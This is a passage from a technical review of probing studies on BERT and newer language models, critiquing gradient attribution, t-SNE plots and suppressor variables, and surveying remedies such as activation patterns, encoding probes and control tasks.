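The most direct control is to train a probe on the separator's vector alone, which removes the average and its factor of $1/n$. If accuracy at layer 12 stayed near 0.44, that vector alone would contain the length. If accuracy fell to chance, about 0.04 for 24 equally common lengths, the probe on the average must have got the length from the averaging step or from other tokens.

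The probes on the opening token are close to this control, since they also read a single vector. Their accuracy of 0.25 at layer 12 is well above guessing, so a single vector can contain some information about length even in the last layer. But the opening token always has the same position, so their accuracy is weak evidence about what the separator retains from its own position vector.

Another control would keep the other tokens but give the separator the same weight in every sentence, for example by averaging the other vectors first and then adding one tenth of the separator's vector. The final full stop would need the same treatment, or it would bring back the factor of $1/n$. For the reverse experiment, a researcher could replace every separator vector with the layer's average separator vector, leave the pooling unchanged, and retrain the probe. If accuracy did not change, the probe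 would not need any position information from the separator.

Two checks require no new training. The first is to plot the separator's unnormalised score against sentence length, since a linear probe gives a constant separator the same signed score in every sentence. The second is to see how the probe's errors change with sentence length. A probe that relies on $1/n$ should make much larger errors on long sentences, because $1/n$ changes by 0.033 between 5 and 6 tokens but by only 0.0013 between 27 and 28. If the information came from positions stored with random errors in all the token vectors, the errors would shrink, because a longer sentence would provide more vectors to average.

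Changing the pooling method can also shift the credit to another token. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used the same tasks, BERT version and training settings, but let the probe learn a weight for each token and layer. For sentence length, the weight went to the opening token, which Mohebbi and colleagues had left out of their average. Niu and colleagues explain this by the token's role as a summary of the sentence. Their probe could draw on the lower layers, where the opening token alone gives an accuracy of up to 0.88. Learned weights and gradient scores measure different things, but this result makes it hard to claim that the separator is where BERT stores sentence length.

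### Punctuation in newer language models

The BERT result dates from 2021 and concerns an encoder, whereas most current language models are decoders, like GPT. Tokens in a decoder cannot draw on later ones, so the full stop is often the first token whose vector can contain information about the whole sentence. Its role therefore differs from the one it has in BERT.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text can be recovered from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and was among the worst from nouns. The vectors of punctuation marks in these models thus contain a good deal of information about the preceding text, but so do those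 of words like "the", which showed no position pattern in BERT's upper layers. The two findings are compatible because the BERT result concerns only position, not the content of the preceding text.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that requires finding facts in a long text. Deleting common function words lowered accuracy more. These experiments change the text itself, so part of the drop may occur because the sentences are harder to understand, not because the model has lost places to store information.

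Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, set token vectors to zero inside the model without changing the text. They fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions about a few short sentences. At five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the full stops and the question mark, but stayed high when they zeroed everything else. This was true of only one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

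In GPT-2's upper layers, the effect came from the question mark, which is also the last token of the prompt. Decoders normally compute their answer from the last token, so its importance there may have little to do with punctuation. The full stops are better evidence that punctuation matters. They were necessary in GPT-2's first five layers, though not sufficient. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt, GPT-2 and DeepSeek often answered according to the other prompt's sentence, most often when the replacement was at layer 4. Gemma's answers hardly changed. The information stored at a full stop therefore seems to differ a lot between models, and a result from BERT is weak evidence about any of them.

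Some model components respond specifically to the end of a sentence. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) catalogues sparse autoencoder features, learned directions into which a model's internal vectors can be decomposed. Several have labels such as "sentence-ending full stops" or "sentence-final periods". A feature that is active with about the same strength at every final full stop would produce the $1/n$ signal in an average, even though it encodes no position.

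Current models can also track position in detail when a task requires it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model adds up token lengths to keep a running character count, which it represents along a curve in its vector space and uses for this prediction. Because the curve bends, its projection onto a single direction may not rise steadily with the count, so a linear probe for position could miss part of what such a model represents.

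## Grammatical number, tense and word order in BERT

Sentence length is a property of the whole sentence, but number and tense usually show in the form of individual words, so a probe may find them in a token vector that contains no information from neighbouring tokens. Word order can't be seen in any single word. The table gives the accuracies that Mohebbi and colleagues report for their four remaining tasks at selected layers. The last row is the averaged-word-vector baseline from Conneau and colleagues.

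| Layer | Object number | Tense | Swapped words | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Static word vectors | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The curves for number and tense are nearly flat, and for tense BERT's best layers only match the static vectors. The baseline is again high because of redundancy, as the main verb's tense is also the majority tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. Conneau and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 85.0% for tense from parser errors. BERT's 0.89 exceeds it, but that estimate comes from 200 sentences and has a margin of about five points.

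### Articles and word endings

The articles "a" and "an" and the word-piece ##s are among the tokens with the highest gradient-times-activation scores for object number. The word-pieces ##ed and ##s score high for tense in all layers. BERT's tokenizer keeps common words such as "children" and "works" whole and splits rarer ones, marking every piece that continues a word with ##. A rare plural noun or third-person singular verb may therefore end in the separate token ##s.

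Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that the articles and ##s are "mainly responsible for encoding object's number information across layers". The ranking can't support this because it includes only frequent tokens. The threshold for sentence length was 128 occurrences. Few nouns are that common in 10,000 sentences, so a word like "horses" could score very high whenever it occurs and still be left out. The token ##s is included because it is the ending of many different nouns.

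Word-pieces also weaken the benchmark's safeguard against probes memorising target words. The token ##s occurs in both training and test sentences, so a probe can learn from the training nouns that ##s means plural. Conneau and colleagues classed number and tense as semantic tasks because they assumed that a model treats words as unanalysed units, which is not true of the words that BERT splits.

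Other work supports the importance of endings. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) trained probes on 247 tasks in 42 languages, each to predict one grammatical feature of a target word. When the tokenizer split the target word, they compared probing its first piece with probing its last. The last piece gave better results in 98% of the tasks. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) reports that the gap between first and last piece is larger in lower layers than in higher ones, and smaller in English than in languages with rich morphology. One would expect this if the ending holds the information at first and token mixing then spreads it to the rest of the word.

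Mixing also works in the other direction, so a high score for ##s may not come from the letter "s". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that large language models build a representation of the whole word at its last token. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in English to layer 1 of Llama2-7B. Attention passes a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own vector. In a decoder, only the last piece can draw on all the others, so BERT may distribute the information differently, but the vector at ##s in its upper layers could still represent a whole plural noun.

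### What a high score for "a" shows

The article "a" only goes with singular nouns, so its vector could indicate "singular" even before BERT's first layer. Attention could also have carried the object's number from the noun into that vector. The gradient score would be high in both cases.

The flat accuracy curve fits both explanations. If each cue stays at its own word, the average contains much the same evidence in every layer. If attention copies the noun's number to other tokens, more tokens carry the same information, but accuracy improves little if the probe could already decode it.

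Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, separated context from word form by generating five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". Only the noun itself reveals its number in these sentences, because "the" and past-tense verbs have the same form with singular and plural nouns. The researchers trained a separate probe for each position, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences per task. Probes on static word vectors performed at chance everywhere except at the target noun. BERT's final-layer vectors strongly encoded the object's number at every position, including both occurrences of "the".

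BERT can therefore use context to encode a noun's number in the vector of an article. Tense spreads less well to other words. Of the three verb properties that Klafka and Ettinger tested, it was the hardest to recover from BERT's vectors. Acs and colleagues' results also suggest that context adds little for tense. Averaged over languages, their probes on multilingual BERT reached 91.7% on the tense of verbs, compared with 90.9% for fastText, which builds a static vector for each word from its character sequences. For the number of nouns, the figures were 93.5% and 90.1%. A high score for ##ed is thus more likely to reflect the token itself than a high score for an article is.

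For "a", however, both sources are available, and the probe may use the easier one. The two articles that Mohebbi and colleagues name, "a" and "an", both mark the singular by their form. Signed scores could separate the two explanations in sentences such as "A farmer sold horses". The vector of "a" should push towards "singular" if the probe relies on the article's form, and towards "plural" if the vector holds the number of the object, "horses". The scores of "the" would also be informative, because its form favours neither answer.

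### The two clusters of ##s

The token ##s is a better test of context because the same piece can make a noun plural or put a verb in the present tense. Mohebbi and colleagues collected its vectors from many sentences in the tense task, plotted them with t-SNE, and coloured each point by the tense label of the sentence. After the first layers, the points formed two clusters, one for verbs and one for plural nouns. The noun cluster can contain both colours because plural nouns occur in sentences of either tense.

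They also plotted four words that BERT doesn't split. "Does" and "works" fell in the verb cluster, and "men" and "children" in the noun cluster. Every ##s enters BERT with the same vector apart from position, so the separation must come from the surrounding tokens, including the first part of the word.

The t-SNE plot for ##s is evidence that vectors with the same function tend to be each other's neighbours, but it doesn't establish the "distinct subspaces" that *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* describes. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This is because t-SNE's output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every squared distance. For example, if the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 4 between clusters,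 adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104. The clusters have almost merged, but the plot is the same. The order of the distances also stays the same, which is why the plot is still evidence about which vectors are neighbours.

The position of the four unsplit words is weaker evidence than it looks. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE often places distant outliers in the nearest group. "Men" could be far from every ##s vector and still appear among the plural nouns because it is slightly closer to them than to the verbs.

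The clusters may instead reflect only part of speech, not number or tense, since one contains nouns and the other verbs. Adding "man", "child" and "worked" to the plot would test this. If "man" appeared beside "men", the noun cluster would not be specific to plurals.

A score computed on the original vectors would be more reliable than a plot. Alongside a t-SNE plot of phrase types in BERT, Jawahar and colleagues clustered the full vectors and measured how well the clusters matched the true types on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12. The same calculation for ##s would show how clearly each layer separates its two functions.

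### Labelling errors and word endings

Mohebbi and colleagues dropped the subject-number task because names were mislabelled. These errors would have been especially harmful in a study of attribution. In "Justus was an unusual man", the parser seems to have taken the final "s" of the name for a plural ending. A probe scores better on such labels if it treats any final "s" as a plural, and gradient attribution then traces its predictions to the word endings.

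They suggest that these errors explain the low ceiling that Conneau and colleagues estimated for subject number. But that ceiling, 88.0%, is higher than the ceilings for object number and tense, which they kept. The errors in object number and tense may have less to do with word endings, but someone would have to check this by hand before relying on the scores of ##s and ##ed.

### Swapped neighbouring words

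In half the sentences of this task, two neighbouring words are swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?". The human ceiling is 98%. Averaged static vectors give chance accuracy because the average is the same in any word order. Averaging BERT's starting vectors has the same limitation, at least before the model rescales them, since both versions of a sentence contain the same words and the same positions. The information the probe uses must therefore arise as BERT mixes tokens. Consistent with this, Jawahar and colleagues found that a BERT with random weights stayed within half a point of 50% in every layer on both order tasks. The question about "a", whether the cue is simply the word's own form, does not arise here.

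The benchmark doesn't record which words were swapped, so Mohebbi and colleagues took the intact test sentences and swapped two random adjacent words in each, excluding punctuation and the beginning of the sentence. In one example, swapping "at" and "the" sharply raised their gradient scores. To test this on the whole set, they gave each token a 1 if it belonged to a swapped word and a 0 otherwise, and computed the rank correlation between these values and the gradient scores. The average correlation grew strongly over the first few layers in the altered sentences, but not in the originals.

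This correlation has a ceiling well below 1, which matters for judging its size. With two swapped tokens in a sentence of $n$ tokens, all others tie at 0, and even a perfect ranking reaches only

$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{6(n-2)}{n^2-1}}$$

This is 0.70 for 10 tokens and 0.52 for 20. A moderate correlation can therefore mean that the swapped words rank at or near the top in most sentences.

### Two checks without a classifier

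A probe learns its weights from labels, so its scores might reflect a peculiarity of the training. To check this, Mohebbi and colleagues looked for the same pattern directly in BERT's vectors. They measured the cosine distance between each token's vectors before and after the swap. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and grows with the angle between them. The vectors of the swapped words changed more than those of other words, and the size of their change followed the probe's accuracy from layer to layer.

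This confirms the location that the gradient scores indicated. It is weaker evidence that the vectors encode an abnormality, because a swapped word has a new position and new neighbours, so its vector would change even if the new order were equally acceptable. Cosine distance also doesn't measure whether the change points in a consistent direction across sentences, and a probe can only use a change that does.

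For a linear probe, one calculation would combine both kinds of evidence. If $h_i$ is a token's vector in the original and $h'_i$ its vector in the swapped sentence, the logit changes by

$$z' - z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot (h'_i - h_i)$$

Each term is one token's exact share of the change. The two swapped words may rank highest individually but contribute less in total than the rest of the sentence. For example, suppose that in a sentence of 15 tokens the projection on $w$ rises by 1 for each swapped word and by 0.2 for each of the others. The swapped words contribute 2 to the sum, and the other thirteen tokens contribute 2.6.

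The other check, on attention, comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020), which proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the attention weight alone, because a large weight on a short vector contributes little. BERT tends to pass on longer vectors from rarer words, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length, while the attention weights show almost no such relation. Frequent words like "a" thus tend to contribute less to other tokens than their weights suggest, even if a probe finds them useful.

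Mohebbi and colleagues computed this length, which they call the attention norm, for every pair of tokens:

$$\beta_{ij} = \left\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{12} \alpha_{ij}^{(k)} f^{(k)}(h_j) \right\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{(k)}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$ when it updates token $i$, and $f^{(k)}$ is the transformation that the head applies to $h_j$ before adding it. They made one table of these values for the original sentence and one for the swapped sentence, put the second table back in the original order, and took the difference. They then centred the tables on the swap and averaged over all sentences. Most of the change was in what the two swapped words received from their neighbourhood, though in higher layers it spread slightly to other tokens.

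They suggest that these changes are the source of the altered token vectors. The measurement shows where attention changed, but an attention head that always puts its weight on the next token would produce a similar pattern after any swap, whether or not the result was grammatical. From the second layer on, the inputs to attention have also changed, so the attention norms and the cosine distances partly measure the same thing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements. The norm also leaves out the direction of a contribution, the feed-forward network, and the part of each token's vector that comes from the token itself.

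A control could swap words without making the sentence unacceptable, such as two adjectives in a list. If the vectors of those words changed just as much, the cosine distances and attention norms would be measuring the change in position. If the vectors changed less, or in a different direction, the evidence that BERT encodes the abnormality would be much stronger.

### Swapped clauses

The task with swapped clauses is harder because both versions are grammatical. Mohebbi and colleagues give the example "the glass broke and i cut myself", which becomes "i cut myself and the glass broke". Only the sequence of events makes the altered version odd. People judge 85% of the sentences correctly. The probe's accuracy rises more slowly than for swapped words, to 0.76 at layer 9, and then falls to 0.72.

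"And" and "but" are among the highest-scoring tokens, and their scores increase through the layers. To check this without a classifier, Mohebbi and colleagues took the 9,883 test sentences that contain one of these words, restored the original order where necessary, and compared the token vectors of the two versions. The conjunction's vector changed most, while those of other words hardly changed on average. The distance between the vectors, the gradient score and the accuracy followed similar curves across layers. Mohebbi and colleagues concluded that BERT "somehow encodes oddity in the coordinator representations".

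The conjunction would probably change most however natural the new order is. In the example, "and" moves from between "broke" and "i" to between "myself" and "the", while a word like "glass" keeps both its neighbours. If BERT mainly mixes nearby tokens, the vector of "and" will change more than that of "glass". The missing comparison is with sentences like "he sang and she danced", where either order is fine.

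The similar curves add little to this. Each has only 12 points, and neighbouring layers have similar values because each layer builds on the one before. Any quantity that rises until the upper layers and then falls would correlate with the accuracy.

The ranking also excludes BERT's opening token, because Mohebbi and colleagues left it out of the average. Yet a probe does better on this token alone than on the average of the others, reaching 78.7% at layer 9 in Jawahar and colleagues' work. The conjunction may be the most useful of the remaining tokens without being the main place where BERT holds information about the order of clauses.

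Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested more directly whether anomalies make token vectors unusual. Without using labels, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each layer's token vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences, then measured how improbable the vectors of a new sentence were. They tested this on pairs of one normal and one anomalous sentence, counting the method as correct when the anomalous sentence was less probable. At BERT's best layer, it was correct for 95.3% of pairs with an error in subject-verb agreement and 97.0% of pairs with a mismatch between determiner and noun, such as "that grocery stores". The determiner-noun result is further evidence that BERT's vectors reflect whether a noun's number fits its context.

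For violations of common sense, the method did no better than chance. One set of 44 sentence pairs tested reversed roles, such as a customer serving a waitress, and the method was right on 59% of them, which is not significantly above half. Recognizing these sentences as odd requires knowledge of the world, as it does with swapped clauses. Li and colleagues did not test swapped clauses, and a probe can find a direction that separates two classes even when neither looks unusual under a Gaussian. But their result casts doubt on "oddity" as a description of what changes in the vector of "and". The vector may only record which clause came first, and the probe may learn which orders are typical.

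## When the score reflects the classifier and not the representation

Tokens such as "a" and the full stop can have high gradient scores even if their vectors hold no information about the property, in which case there is no need to explain how it got there. This happens when the probe gives weight to a suppressor variable, which helps only by cancelling noise in another variable. The score then reflects how the classifier solves its task, and a researcher who reads it as a finding about BERT will look for the property in the wrong place.

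### How a classifier subtracts noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the problem for brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. In their simplest example, one channel measures the signal of interest $s$ plus a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat. A second channel measures only the distractor:

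$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best linear classifier has the weights $w = (1, -1)$, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no information about the signal. We can conclude from the weights only that at least one of the channels contains such information.

Tokens can play the same roles. Suppose the signal $s$ is 1 for "plural" and −1 for "singular", and the distractor $d$ is 3 or −3, independently of the signal. Token A has the vector $(s+d,\ 0)$ and token B the vector $(0,\ d)$. Their average is half of $(s+d,\ d)$, so the best weights again point along (1, −1). The table gives each token's projection on these weights, which is its score for "plural" up to a common factor.

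| Signal | Distractor | Token A | Score of A | Token B | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (4, 0) | 4 | (0, 3) | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 3) | −3 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | (−2, 0) | −2 | (0, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | (−4, 0) | −4 | (0, −3) | 3 | −1 |

In the first row, B looks like strong evidence against "plural". But B has the same vector and the same score in the second row, where the signal is the opposite. In the third row, B ranks above A, even though A is the only token with information about the signal. The sums are correct in every row, so the exact decomposition of a linear probe's output does not prevent misleading scores.

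A probe for object number could face this situation. Suppose that one dimension of the averaged vector counts plural nouns whatever their role, so that the subject's number is noise. A present-tense verb reveals the subject's number, and a probe can use it to correct the count:

| Sentence | Plural nouns | Verb ends in "-s" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer sells a horse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The farmers sell a horse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
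| The farmer sells horses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The farmers sell horses | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum is 2 if the object is plural and 1 if it is singular, but the noun count alone can't distinguish the second sentence from the third. The verb ending alone doesn't help predict object number, because it occurs equally often with singular and plural objects. Yet the probe gives it as much weight as a plural noun. The high score of ##s for object number could therefore come partly from verbs whose vectors contain no information about the object. In real text, subject and object number may be related, and the verb would then be only partly a suppressor.

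A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two channels have correlated noise, but only the first differs between the classes. The first channel's correlation with the class label is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and the classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Looking only at the highest scores therefore doesn't rule out suppressors.

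### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues call a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the signal. Their remedy is to convert it into a forward model, which describes how the measurements vary with the signal. For a linear classifier with the output $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, they replace the weights with the activation pattern

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

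where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry is the slope of a regression of one input on the classifier's output. With the signal and distractor from the table, $x_1$ has a variance of 10, $x_2$ has a variance of 9, and their covariance is also 9. The output equals the signal, so its variance is 1, and

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

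The suppressor gets exactly zero. It also gets zero in the example where its weight was twice as large.

The pattern applies to the dimensions of the averaged vector, so applying it to tokens takes some care. If $a$ replaces $w$ in the token score, token A scores 4 in the first row and token B scores 0, as they should, but the scores no longer add up to the probe's output. In the second row, A scores 2 although the signal is −1. B scores 0 only because the distractor has its own dimension, and a token that held only noise in the first dimension would still get a score.

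Taking the covariance token by token avoids both difficulties. With $c_i = w \cdot h_i / n$ for the contribution of token $i$ to the logit $z$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, z)$$

so the covariances divide up the variance of the probe's output. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, A's share is $\mathrm{Cov}(s+d,\ s) = 1$ and B's is $\mathrm{Cov}(-d,\ s) = 0$. Real sentences differ in their words, so a researcher would first add up the contributions of all occurrences of "a", or of ##s, in each sentence. The result is one number per word for the whole test set, and no longer explains a single sentence.

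The remedy assumes that the inputs are a linear function of the signal plus noise, and it needs representative data to estimate the covariances. The classifier must also have removed the distractor completely. Common training practices such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights, can prevent this. For example, with the weights (1, −0.8), the output is $s + 0.2d$, and its covariances with the two inputs are 2.8 and 1.8. The suppressor's score is now almost two thirds of the informative input's.

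Using the true labels instead of the probe's output would bring the suppressor's score back to zero. But Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) point out in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that the result would explain the task rather than the model.

### Attribution methods that give a suppressor credit

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposed that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a criterion that does not depend on any model. Most of the attribution methods it tested on synthetic data failed this criterion by highlighting suppressors.

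Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out why. They took a problem with two features, only the first of which differs between the classes. The features' noise has the correlation $c$ and the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best classifier is linear, and its weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

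The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated, and it grows as the suppressor's own noise shrinks. Wilming and colleagues then derived each method's scores for this classifier. The gradient, integrated gradients, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss in accuracy), and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does the usual form of SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. For this classifier, SHAP multiplies each weight by its input, which gives the gradient-times-activation score.

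Activation patterns and a few other methods give the suppressor a score of zero. One of these, FIRM, measures how much the model's average output changes with the value of a feature. The methods that succeed all use the statistics of the training data, while most of those that fail use only the model. But a version of SHAP that uses the data to account for correlations between features still gives the suppressor a non-zero score.

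These results are for a linear problem with a perfect suppressor. Wilming and colleagues expect that real suppressors often contain a little of the signal, in which case it is unclear what score would be correct. In deep networks, other distortions may matter more. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared several possible causes of high attribution scores, including suppression and novelty at test time, and concluded that a feature's salience drives the scores, not how informative it is about the task. For a probe, the nearest equivalent of salience is the length of a token vector, since a longer vector gets a higher gradient-times-activation score whatever it contains.

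### Which question the score answers

A defender of gradient scores can reply that the probe does use the suppressor, token B. Replacing B's vector (0, 3) with zeros would raise the sum of the scores from 1 to 4, so a method that gave B a score of zero would be wrong about the probe.

Haufe and colleagues accept both prediction and localisation as legitimate aims. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient has to predict the patient's intention as accurately as possible, using whichever channels help. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where in the brain a function is located, and could remove the wrong tissue by following the classifier's weights. An engineer who runs a probe as a monitor is interested in prediction, and the gradient score shows which token vectors can change the monitor's output. A claim that certain tokens are "mainly responsible for encoding" object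 number is about localisation. Mohebbi and colleagues chose their score to explain the representations, so the objection applies to their conclusions even if every score describes the probe correctly.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, go further and question the idea of "using" a feature. In the two-channel example, the output $x_1 - x_2$ doesn't depend on the distractor, because a stronger heartbeat changes both channels by the same amount. Changing $x_2$ alone would change the output, but that never happens in the data. Whether the classifier uses $x_2$ therefore depends on which change one considers. They also note that removing a suppressor makes a classifier less accurate, so ablating parts of the probe's input can't show that a feature is a suppressor.

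In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) tested how often suppressors reach the top of a ranking, arguing that the examples in the original warning had unusually weak signals. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in one patient's brain and added an artificial signal to some of them, varying its strength and the number of electrodes. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the electrodes by weight. Electrodes without the added signal got substantial weight only when that signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives, mostly with strong signals.

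Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concede that it isn't easy to tell which case a real dataset belongs to. Probes on BERT could well be among the harder ones. Token mixing copies the same material into many token vectors, so their noise is probably correlated, and correlated noise makes subtraction worthwhile. The object-number task is a more likely candidate than the swapped-word task because its probe's accuracy never exceeds 0.86, although wrong labels may account for some of the errors.

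### Probes with a hidden layer

A nonlinear probe has no single weight vector to convert into a pattern. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model near one input with a linear function, as LIME or the gradient does. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the linear function's output across the training examples near that input.

They illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier multiplies $x_1 - x_3$ by $x_2 + x_3$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is rarely zero. But the contributions of $d$ cancel in the full linear approximation, so the covariance of $x_3$ with the approximation's output is zero.

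PatternLocal is supposed to be local, but its derivation uses the covariances of the entire dataset. If the neighbourhood is small and equally wide in all directions, the examples in it are spread about equally in all directions. The correlation between the noise in different features then disappears, and the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again. There is therefore a trade-off between local accuracy and the removal of suppressors.

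On synthetic images, PatternLocal located the informative pixels in the nonlinear tasks clearly better than the other attribution methods did. In one task with correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method on images with known correct answers, which nobody has for BERT. PatternLocal also assumes that a feature means the same thing in every example, which is true of the 768 dimensions of an averaged vector but not of the third token in a sentence.

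### Predicting the vector from the property

Another option is to leave out the classifier. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) train an "encoding probe", a regression that predicts a token vector from known properties of the token and its sentence. They then remove one group of properties, retrain the regression, and measure how much more of the vectors' variance is unexplained. In the two-channel example, a regression of $x_2$ on the signal has a slope of zero, so the suppressor gets no credit. Unlike an activation pattern, the regression uses the property itself instead of a classifier's estimate of it.

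For BERT, Shen and colleagues used static word vectors and a group of properties they call syntax, which contained the word's part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the parse tree and position, as well as the length of the sentence. Removing either group left more variance unexplained in every layer, and removing the word vectors had the larger effect. The syntactic group therefore explains some variance that the identity of the word does not, though some of that variance may reflect position or sentence length rather than grammar.

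The two directions of probing can give very different results. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech model, to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers with accuracy well above the baseline, but in the encoding probe the sounds explained almost none of the variance. Both results are correct, because a property can take up a tiny part of a vector and still be easy to read. A small contribution in an encoding probe therefore does not mean that the property is absent.

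An encoding probe could predict BERT's vector for the article "a" from the object's number, the subject's number, the tense and the next word. If leaving out the object's number made no difference to the prediction, there would be little reason to say that BERT stores it there. The result would depend on which properties are included, because the effect of a relevant property that is left out can be attributed to another. Shen and colleagues also caution that the measured contribution of a group of features depends on how many numerical values represent it, and that the method is observational, so it can't show what BERT does with the information.

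### Control tasks and selectivity

A classifier can add something of its own by cancelling noise or, if it has enough capacity, by memorising the training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this memorisation. Its control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can learn it only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

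They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the second could have done so largely by memorising words. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Using a small hidden layer improved it, and so did training on fewer sentences, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one.

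Selectivity also depends on the representation, because the probe must identify a word from its vector before it can look up the word's random tag, and some representations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts a language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its result on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation can still contribute when the labels are random. Otherwise, a probe should learn the control task equally well from any representation.

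*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits, and comparisons based on this measure depend less on probe settings than comparisons based on accuracy.

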